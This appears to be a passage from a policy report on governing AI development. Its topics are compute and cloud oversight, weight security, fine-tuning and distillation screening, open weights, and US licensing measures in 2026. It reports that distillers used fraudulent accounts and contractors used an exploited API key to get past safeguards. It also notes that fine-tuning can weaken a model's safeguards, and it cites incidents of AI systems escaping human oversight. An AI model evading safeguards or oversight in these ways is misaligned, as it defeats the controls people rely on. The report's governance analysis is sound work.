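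### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records such as names, addresses and payment details, and report foreign training runs as the 2023 order called for. The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal, which lost part of its legal basis when the order was revoked.

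The November 2026 rule indirectly introduces some of the same checks. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate whether customers have direct or indirect owners in the restricted countries. A data centre in Malaysia therefore has a legal reason to find out who controls a start-up that wants 1,000 chips. An American provider renting out chips at home has much less legal reason to do so, unless it sees signs of a weapons or military-intelligence project.

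Identity checks help most when the builder's name should raise concern, as with a known military laboratory. They are weaker against front companies and resellers. Determined users can easily get through ordinary sign-up checks, as Chinese companies did, according to Anthropic, when they used fraudulent accounts to distil its models. However, a provider can investigate the customer behind an order for 1,000 chips more thoroughly than the holder of a chatbot account.

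If a university group did not realise its project was dangerous, checking the group's identity would not reveal the danger. The provider would have to ask what the group was training and know enough biology to judge the answer.

### What a provider can observe

A cloud company already records most of what it needs to estimate training compute, because it bills customers for chips and hours. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days, the provider can estimate, without opening the customer's files, that they performed no more than about 2 × 10²⁴ useful operations, assuming the chips ran at a typical speed. The compute used for training may be lower, since some of the time may go on failed runs or other work.

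Power use and network traffic can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, draw a lot of power for days and regularly exchange updates. A finished model that answers questions usually receives traffic from outside, and its workload rises and falls with demand. These patterns are only clues, because developers can disguise them and because reinforcement learning can show both patterns, since the model has to produce many answers during training.

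Bills and power use do not show what data a model is being trained on. If two developers train models with the same design on the same number of tokens, one on DNA and the other on English text, their bills and power use could be almost identical. This would have made the 2023 US executive order's lower reporting threshold for biological models hard to enforce. A provider that saw a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, between the biological and general thresholds, could not have told from usage records whether the customer had to report it.

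A computing provider could ask customers to describe their projects, but the descriptions are only as reliable as the customers. Inspecting the data set or training code would be more reliable but would expose trade secrets or patient records. Some cloud services fine-tune models on files that customers upload, so the provider can scan those files if its contract allows. The provider can inspect far less when a customer rents bare machines and encrypts its data.

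Barnett argues that if a future agreement to restrict AI development still allowed small training runs, or runs in narrow and safe fields, monitors would have to confirm that each chip was running only approved work. Governments that did not trust the monitoring might demand full access to the workloads or, as a last resort, have chips switched off while inspectors watched. That level of suspicion makes sense between rival states but would be excessive for a university renting eight chips.

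### What chip-based reporting would add

Measuring how quickly a chip replies to signals from computers at known locations could help verify where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the computer. Several such measurements could show that a chip is not where its owner claims, although slow connections make the estimate less precise.

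The Chip Security Act could introduce this method but would not require it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 committee version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips. Options include location checks and periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an operator could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, and the department could address it in its own rules without a change to the bill.

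Location checks help against smuggling but not against remote use. A chip kept in Malaysia, as its licence requires, passes the check even if someone in Beijing is using it to train a model.

Usage reports would give more direct evidence of training. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the customer's privacy but leaves the subject of the training unknown.

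*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes hardware that could prevent a large training run. A chip might stop after a set amount of computation, need a fresh licence to continue, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. A government could then refuse permission before or during training and rely on the hardware to enforce the refusal. The proposal aims at a global pause in advanced AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these mechanisms are not ready for use, particularly those that need changes to hardware. The mechanisms also would not affect chips already in use unless a software update could add the limits.

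| Measure | What it can reveal or prevent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips sent to China | Direct purchases of restricted chips | In force; case-by-case review for H200-class chips |
| The May 2025 policy statement | Known training for weapons or military intelligence | Apparently still BIS policy |
| Licences for large data centres serving Chinese companies | Large-scale rental in third countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |
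| Regulation of remote access itself | Rental anywhere, including in the United States | House has passed a bill; Senate apparently has not |
| Identity checks on all foreign cloud customers | Who is renting | Proposed in 2024; apparently never final |
| Location checks on exported chips | Diversion to another country | One option in a bill before Congress |
| Usage reports from data centres or chips | Undeclared large runs | Research proposal |
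| Training limits built into chips | Large runs without permission | Research proposal |

### Converting training compute into chip time

The compute totals calculated earlier show how visible each project would be to a provider. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. This is about 40% of its top speed, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another. The conversion is

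chip-hours = C ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600)

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The last column of the table gives the time each project would take on 760 chips, which is about the most that a data centre can offer Chinese companies before the November rule applies.

| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of a 7-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 | One, for 29 hours | About 2 minutes |
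| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10²³ | 70,000 | About 100 | About 4 days |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | About 2,100 | About 12 weeks |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 26 million | About 37,000 | About 4 years |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | About 64,000 | About 7 years |

The November threshold looks reasonable for general-purpose models. A Chinese company limited to 760 chips would need years to match a leading model from 2025, unless it used distributed training to combine several unconnected data centres. But 760 chips could train the larger Evo 2 model in about three months, and eight chips could train the smaller one in a year. Export thresholds that suit frontier language models therefore do little to restrict even the largest biological models.

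The fine-tune, by contrast, would cost less than $90 at $3 per chip-hour. The provider would see one customer using one chip for a little over a day, which would look like an ordinary student project.

Small clusters also matter for research into better training methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed less than eight H100 equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that amount of computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

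Large clusters still matter for research. Scher also notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale, and that some of the most valuable ones show their full benefit only in large runs. A secret group could invent a method on eight chips but might need thousands to find out whether it was useful. For a small biological model, though, the small experiment may already produce the finished model.

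### Which builders the control reaches

A company training a frontier model from scratch is the easiest builder to stop, because it needs tens of thousands of chips and any supplier would notice an order that large. Belfield suggests making access to large numbers of chips conditional on accepting government oversight, which would give suppliers a clear reason to refuse companies that don't accept it. But the largest developers often own their data centres, so there may be no independent cloud provider to check on them. Those checks would have to come from outside auditors or from reports generated by the chips, and American law currently requires neither.

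Export rules can also make a foreign state's largest training runs slower and more expensive, but they do far less to stop it from adapting an existing model. The sixteen H100s that a Chinese military laboratory sought in 2025 come to about 2% of the new threshold for rented computing. Buying them for use in China still requires a licence, but renting the same number in a third country would normally fall below the November rule's threshold. The May 2025 statement has no minimum size and could apply to such a rental, but only if the supplier knew the model was for military intelligence.

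An academic group, a contractor misusing a client's records or a small group intent on harm would rarely need enough chips to attract attention. Many could do the work on machines they already own, so no cloud provider would be in a position to question it.

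## Controlling the models that others build on

A builder who starts from an existing model skips the most expensive part of the work. Training Llama 3.1 from scratch takes about 26 million H100 chip-hours, or roughly $79 million at $3 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens takes about 1,700 chip-hours, or around $5,000. The fine-tuned model keeps most of what the original learned about language, programming and science, so the builder pays only for the specialised training.

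Chip controls barely affect a project this small, so a lot depends on who can obtain a capable model. A builder can steal a closed model's weights, use the model through its developer's service, or download weights that a developer has published.

### Protecting weights from theft

Weights are worth stealing because running a model is much cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

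Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design. They fill terabytes of storage and few employees need a full copy, whereas an engineer can simply remember the design.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
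|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | Staff reach weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
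| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users; eight independent layers |

The levels apply during training and internal research as well as after release, so a developer can use them long before any government review. A weakness in one area can undo strong protection elsewhere. For example, even excellent network security will not stop an employee who has permission to copy the weights, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2.

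The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 1 megabyte per second. That is enough for about 250,000 tokens per second, but a thief would need 23 days to copy the weights. If the service needed 100 times as much capacity through the same connection, the theft would take less than six hours. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about these limits. Some thought they would be very useful without hurting legitimate customers, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and still not work.

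The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to a few dozen at most, and others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

### Where developers stand in 2026

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the two companies are at or just below SL3. The claim comes from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic objects that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.

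That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic concedes the main point in its August 2026 risk report. It places state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current safeguards, and adds that no frontier developer can stop them. A newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also rates frontier companies at roughly SL3.

Protection against insiders is incomplete too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post analysing the company's document, says that Anthropic's monitoring does not yet cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Copying a company's model weights takes much more than breaking in, but a foreign intelligence service would have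 far more money and time than a small firm.

Both companies have responded by hiring people from American intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). New staff can't close the gap quickly. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that developing even the option of protecting some weights from state hackers could take years. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security agencies.

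Some proposals would bring in that help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the original RAND study, calls for a national effort to reach the top level. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes a small trial of highly secure computing for running models and recommends that the National Security Agency help developers detect threats.

Developers still choose most of their own security measures. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare four ways to improve them:

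- **A legal mandate** could set the highest standard and cover every high-risk developer, but would cost the industry most.
- **Conditions on federal contracts** would cover only companies that want government business.
- **Certification by an industry body** would give companies more say over the rules, which might make the rules weaker.
- **Voluntary cooperation** would impose no burden, but would leave security uneven.

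The case for a mandate is strongest at SL4 and SL5. A company would pay for that protection itself, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so the company has too little incentive to spend enough.

### Vetting customers and screening fine-tuning jobs

A provider that hosts a model may offer fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a copy of the model on them. This counts as development, whereas asking the model questions is only use. The copy stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can check the customer, the data and the result, and can delete the copy if it finds a problem.

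A provider that checks its customers can offer the same model to different customers on different terms. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to the blog post on the company's risk report. Fable 5 is generally available, with classifiers that block more requests, while only invited customers can use Mythos 5.

Vetting fails if someone gets round the account system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks the models available to them included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody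 took any weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route, which would not have worked against a stolen copy.

Before a fine-tuning job starts, software can scan the uploaded examples for warning signs, such as pathogen sequences or instructions for attacking computer systems, and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Providers do not appear to have published error rates for this screening. The nearest figure is for conversations, where Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of harmful prompts in preliminary tests.

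Suppose a screen for fine-tuning data performed equally well and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs. If 10 out of 10,000 jobs were harmful, it would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. Fewer than one in ten flagged jobs would be harmful, but a small team could review all 110 or so. A provider could not review every flagged chat as closely, because there are far more chats than fine-tuning jobs.

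Scanning a customer's files is least effective when dangerous data looks ordinary, as coding exercises do. Labelled satellite photographs, for instance, could serve a farming company or a targeting system. In such cases the customer's identity and stated purpose may reveal more than the files.

Providers should therefore test the tuned model as well. They can give the original and the tuned copy the same dangerous requests and compare how often each refuses. They can also compare scores on harmless questions related to weapons work, which may show whether the copy has gained knowledge. Testing is worthwhile even when the customer is honest. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards without the customer intending it.

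These tests happen after training, but a provider can run them before the customer uses the copy. A failed test would then stop the project at the development stage.

### Detecting distillation

Distillation is harder to control, because the builder trains the student model elsewhere and the provider sees only questions and answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies attribute distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to six Chinese companies. These are the main models of four American developers, so a builder blocked by one developer might switch to another.

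RAND's SL3 includes limits on the number of requests from one account, but these are not enough, probably because an attacker can spread requests across many accounts. Anthropic linked roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese laboratories. Those accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each, which an active paying customer could easily match.

A provider has to find connections between accounts, such as shared payment details, similar sign-up information or large batches of questions covering one skill. It can also show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which gives a student model less to copy but makes it harder for legitimate customers to find mistakes.

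Detection works best against large campaigns. Some researchers have distilled a skill from about 1,000 answers, so two accounts of average size could collect enough. A provider would be unlikely to notice them by volume alone, although its safeguards should still block the most dangerous questions.

Builders can also avoid the provider altogether by buying genuine customers' conversations with its model from third parties. Martindale (2026) suggests in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies may be able to stop direct distillation campaigns fairly easily, but not these purchases. Providers can forbid resale in their contracts, but would have trouble detecting it.

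Neither Anthropic nor its main competitors appear to have published a false-alarm rate for their distillation detection. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how many harmless researchers and businesses lose their accounts. They also cannot tell how many distillation campaigns go unnoticed.

### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, see how others train them or fix a safeguard that proves faulty. A leak has the same effect, and RAND knew of one or perhaps two leading models that had leaked by 2024.

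Open models are now close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated on 3 December that the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is larger for some dangerous skills. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

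If these gaps persist, a dangerous skill that first appears in a closed model may appear about six months later in a model anyone can download. Protecting closed weights would then mainly delay the spread of such skills. The delay is still useful in cybersecurity, because software companies can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good one. It is less useful in biology, where a new vaccine or treatment usually takes longer than six months to develop.

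### Export rules on weights

The United States came close to restricting exports of some closed weights in 2025. On 13 January, the Biden administration published a rule that created export category 4E091 for certain closed models, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The category covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each strong open release could therefore have reduced the number of models covered.

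BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The rule would mainly have affected companies that wanted to store or run their weights in foreign data centres, since anyone stealing weights would not have applied for a licence.

Applying export rules to open weights would be much harder. According to an argument published in Just Security, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would defeat the purpose of open access. These checks also would not stop people from sharing copies afterwards.

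Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most likely ones are things that a government can still withhold, since controls cannot retrieve weights that have already been published. Officials could require a licence before a developer publishes weights or sends them abroad, although a licence to publish would raise free-speech problems. They can restrict the chips that foreign organisations need to run or adapt a large open model. They may also be able to restrict access to hosted closed models, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026.

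Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, is more sceptical and argues that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. The two positions are compatible, because a rule that failed to keep China behind might still make it harder for a particular military laboratory to get the best model.

American rules also do little to control weights that a Chinese company trains and publishes itself, which is a serious limitation when the strongest open model is Chinese.

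### Weights that resist harmful fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to make published weights safer by building in protection that survives further training. Chan and colleagues list one version, which they call weight-locking, among the safeguards for biological models. The aim is to make restoring a dangerous capability slow and expensive while still letting honest users adapt the model for other work.

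One approach is to simulate attacks while training the model. The training software repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how much of the dangerous skill returns, and adjusts the original so that the next attempt restores less of it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) found that this protection withstood harmful fine-tuning for much longer than earlier methods did, but somewhat weakened the model's ordinary abilities.

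Leaving dangerous material out of a model's initial training data also helps. *Deep Ignorance* found that language models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much harmful fine-tuning as models with safeguards added later. However, the models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt.

The results are encouraging but don't justify treating a protected model as safe to publish. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that such protections can seem much stronger than they are, and that fairly small changes to a test can reverse its result. A developer tests a limited number of attacks before publication, but outsiders can keep trying in private for years. The evidence comes mostly from language models much smaller than today's leading ones.

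Even a very durable safeguard would protect only the model that has it. A builder could choose an unprotected model with similar capabilities, so the benefit depends on other developers protecting their models too. For now, protected weights are best understood as a deterrent to people with little skill or money.

### The dispute over open weights

The main argument for restricting open weights is that publication can't be undone. A provider that hosts its own model can respond to a mistake by changing its safeguards or closing an account. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic detected and shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, involving cyberattacks, state surveillance, weapons software and biological research. If the same people had used a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider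 could have seen or stopped them.

Supporters of open models reply that outsiders need the weights to examine a model properly. Much of the research on durable safeguards depends on access to weights. Hospitals and government laboratories can run an open model without sending confidential data to an outside company, and academics can repeat an experiment even after a provider has withdrawn the version they used.

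Competition is another reason. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts that open models let small businesses build specialised products cheaply, but opposes exempting them from federal review. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models, believes that open models discourage investment in frontier development. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* responds that he misunderstands how markets create value. Less investment at the frontier could slow the development of dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones, so the argument about investment does little to settle the security question.

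*Open Models, Closed Minds* also argues that a mix of open and closed models lets defensive tools spread widely. The argument is most convincing in cybersecurity, where a small company or a volunteer maintaining free software can use an open model to find flaws. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and people running old equipment may never install the repair. The argument is much less convincing in biology, because a vaccine designer with a better model still has to run trials and manufacture the vaccine.

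China's lead in open models weakens the case for broad American restrictions. If American developers stopped publishing their models, builders could download Chinese models such as Kimi, and American researchers would depend more on foreign models. A ban on Chinese models inside the United States would not stop builders elsewhere from using them. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) instead proposes requiring safety tests for every model, wherever it came from. But if a model's weights are already public, a failed test could only stop law-abiding companies from using it.

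A better basis for release decisions is how much a new model adds to what people can already download. If a specialised biological model can do something dangerous that no public model can, its developer has a strong reason to keep the weights closed and give approved researchers hosted access. For a general cyber model, delaying the release of its weights by several months would let defenders use it first. If a model is no more dangerous than one already online, withholding its weights would protect very little and leave outside researchers with one fewer model to study.

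## Government approval of training and release

Even if a developer keeps a dangerous model's weights closed, it has still built the model. A government that required a licence to train could refuse permission before that happened. No major AI power appears to require such a licence for general-purpose models, and most official review takes place shortly before release.

Licensing had more support a few years ago. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. That year, a framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal proposed that companies building sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. A bill in the 2023–2025 U.S. Congress would have created an AI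 Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing together. CSIS sees a consensus forming since then around a lighter rule requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

### How a licence to train would work

A developer would have to apply for approval before starting a training run that meets certain criteria, such as exceeding a compute threshold or using a particular type of data. The application would describe the model's purpose, the training data, any existing model the project builds on, the expected compute, the people with access to the weights and the planned tests for dangerous skills.

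Officials would have to assess the risk without a model to test. They could look at what similar models learned from similar data, ask for a small trial run, and compare the expected result with models anyone can already download. Such predictions have some basis for biology but a much weaker one for cyber operations, where the plan for a model like Mythos Preview may look like any other coding project.

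Most approvals would come with conditions. A licence might specify where the developer keeps the data and weights, cap the size of the training run, forbid some uses and require separate approval for release. Without that last condition, a developer with permission to train a model could also end up free to publish it.

During the run, the developer would test saved versions of the model at agreed checkpoints. Pausing for each test would be expensive. At $3 per chip-hour, a run on 64,000 H100 chips, about as many as GPT-5 would have needed to finish training in a month, costs about $4.6 million a day, so a week's pause would waste about $32 million. The developer could instead keep training while testers examined a saved copy. But if testing took a week, nearly a quarter of a 30-day run, the model might gain the dangerous skill before anyone saw the results.

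Developers often change their plans, and requiring approval for every change would be unworkable. A licence could instead list the changes that need a new decision, such as adding a restricted data set, greatly increasing the compute or giving the weights to another organisation. For routine adjustments to the training software, the developer would only have to keep a record.

If the office refused an application, it would give written reasons, and the developer could reapply with a narrower plan or appeal to a panel whose members had no part in the decision. The law would also have to specify what happens if the office misses its deadline. An overloaded office will let dangerous projects through if late applications are approved automatically, but automatic refusal would let officials block a project without giving a reason. One compromise would be to send late applications to the appeal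 panel.

### A university group applies

Suppose a university group wants to predict how mutations change the proteins of a respiratory virus, to help design antibody treatments. It plans to fine-tune an existing 3-billion-parameter protein model on measurements of 2 million protein variants. Each variant is about 500 amino acids long, and the model treats each amino acid as one token, so the dataset contains about 1 billion tokens. The training compute is about 6 × 3 billion × 1 billion, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 could finish the training in about 13 hours.

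No existing or proposed compute threshold would cover this project. The group would need to apply for approval only if the requirement were based on the data used. The project's data shows how the virus escapes antibodies and would belong in BDL-3, the second-highest of the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels.

The reviewers would first ask what the model could add beyond public models. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing viral proteins from training data had very different effects on different virus families, so results from one family would be a poor guide to another. A sensible reviewer would approve one family and ask for a pilot using public measurements.

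The licence might then require the group to keep the data and weights in a trusted research environment. It could allow the group to use the model to score mutations it already wants to study, but not to design new viral proteins. The group would need to apply again to publish the weights.

A 13-hour run is too short for checkpoints every few days. The group could instead train on half the data, stop for tests, and continue only if the results were acceptable. One test might measure whether the model had also learned to predict how tightly the virus binds to human cells, which is outside the project's purpose. The result could be hard to interpret, because antibodies often attack the part of a protein that attaches to cells. A model that is good at its intended task may therefore be fairly good at this one too, so the reviewers would have to decide in advance what score would be too high.

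If the group wanted to add data on a second virus family six months later, it would need an amendment to its licence, because the new data could give the model a new capability. If it wanted the model to generate sequences instead of scoring them, it would need to submit a new application. If it switched to a smaller base model but kept the same data and purpose, it would only need to notify the office.

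This much review might be reasonable for a few projects a year at one university, but a national office could face hundreds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that requiring approval for frontier releases works only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. It counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Biology has far more developers, so university committees would probably have to handle most applications.

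### Executive Order 14409

The current US arrangement centres on the release of models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directed agencies to create a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". Only cyber capabilities count, so a biological model could not qualify on its biological capabilities.

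The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model qualifies, give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Developers could ask about a model still "under development", so they could choose to involve officials during training, but the period of access is tied to release.

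Mythos Preview shows how late the order's 30-day period begins. Anthropic's staff had the model for six weeks before its announcement on 7 April 2026. If the order had been in force and partners had received the model on the day of the announcement, the 30 days would have begun on 8 March, when staff had already been using the finished model for 12 days.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. This disclaimer covers only that section and doesn't limit powers the government already has under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

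### The June directive and the export theory

On 12 June the department issued a directive under export rules that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive covered Fable 5 even though that version has stricter safeguards. The department later lifted it, and Fable 5 was generally available by August.

The directive rested on the theory that giving a foreign national access to a hosted model is an export. This is disputed because the weights stay on the company's servers and the user receives only the model's answers.

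Supporters of the theory can cite the rule on deemed exports. A model's answer could contain controlled information, and a developer can't review each of millions of answers. Requiring a licence for the whole service may be more practical.

The main objection is that BIS had long held that selling computing time was not an export, and using someone else's model over the internet looks much the same. Opponents can also argue that Congress would have had little reason to consider the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power to regulate remote access. Supporters can reply that the bill is mainly about rented chips and that Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt.

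BIS can also tell a named company that a particular transaction needs a licence. These powers mostly concern specific dangers, such as weapons programmes or military intelligence users. They are better suited to restricting a known Chinese military laboratory than to restricting every foreign national who might open an account. The theory is therefore more convincing for particular answers and customers than for a whole service.

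No court appears to have ruled on the question. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual form of judicial review, which makes them harder to challenge. A company facing such a directive must weigh a long, uncertain lawsuit against complying.

Even on the government's theory, the directive controlled only access to the two models. Anthropic had already trained them and could presumably have trained another without asking the government for permission.

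### From the August framework to the December deadlines

OpenAI later began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview instead of a general launch. This resembles the staged access in the order, but on its own it is weak evidence of government control. A company may also limit a release because it wants to test safeguards or doesn't have enough chips.

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House had asked companies to review it. The administration had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who can read it and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos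 Preview.

The framework exempts open-weight models. The government may have little to gain from reviewing a model that matches one already online, and it can't make Chinese developers take part. But the exemption also lets an American company publish weights with new cyber capabilities without review, and mistakes are hardest to correct once weights are public.

At the end of September, the White House added a second voluntary arrangement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to it. Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December 2026 estimate, is not among the six.

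The plan had no deadlines until 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

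A permanent monitoring team could notice problems during training, which the 30-day review can't do. But the team works for the developer, and the government has no power to approve or refuse a run.

### Is the American scheme a licence?

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. On this view, officials have created the licence that the order disclaims, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute would normally provide. The June directive makes the criticism plausible because it showed developers that the government could interrupt a launch, so they may treat a request for early access as an instruction.

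Whether the scheme amounts to a licence depends on what happens to a developer that declines. If the developer can launch anyway without losing contracts or facing an export order, the scheme is voluntary. One directive, later lifted, doesn't settle the question. The framework is also secret, so outsiders can't compare what officials asked for with what the order allows.

Others think the review is necessary and should be mandatory. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government safety standards and for independent examination of models both before companies use them internally and before release. They cited incidents over the summer in which AI systems escaped human oversight.

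The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps that a voluntary scheme could leave. Major developers might not take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Making the scheme mandatory would fix only the first gap. It could also increase the risk of spying, another of the service's concerns, because government systems would hold details of more models and so be a more attractive target.

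The administration argues that cooperation works and that heavy regulation would slow American companies down. A voluntary scheme can start quickly. The White House had a signed accord with six large developers less than four months after the order, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. Participants also have reasons to cooperate, such as closer work with security agencies. Earlier agreements gave government testers access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release.

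This is a good argument for keeping the voluntary scheme while Congress debates. It is a much weaker one against any binding rule, because the developers that most need to be stopped are the least likely to volunteer. Even if Congress made the 30-day review compulsory, officials would still not see most models until after training.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how early the government could act.

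| Bill | Main control | Who evaluates models | Power during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers' own safety frameworks, with outside checks | Independent organisations | Emergency suspension, in the July text |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations | Limited, since the licence attaches to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government standards, with tests before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs; emergency halt |

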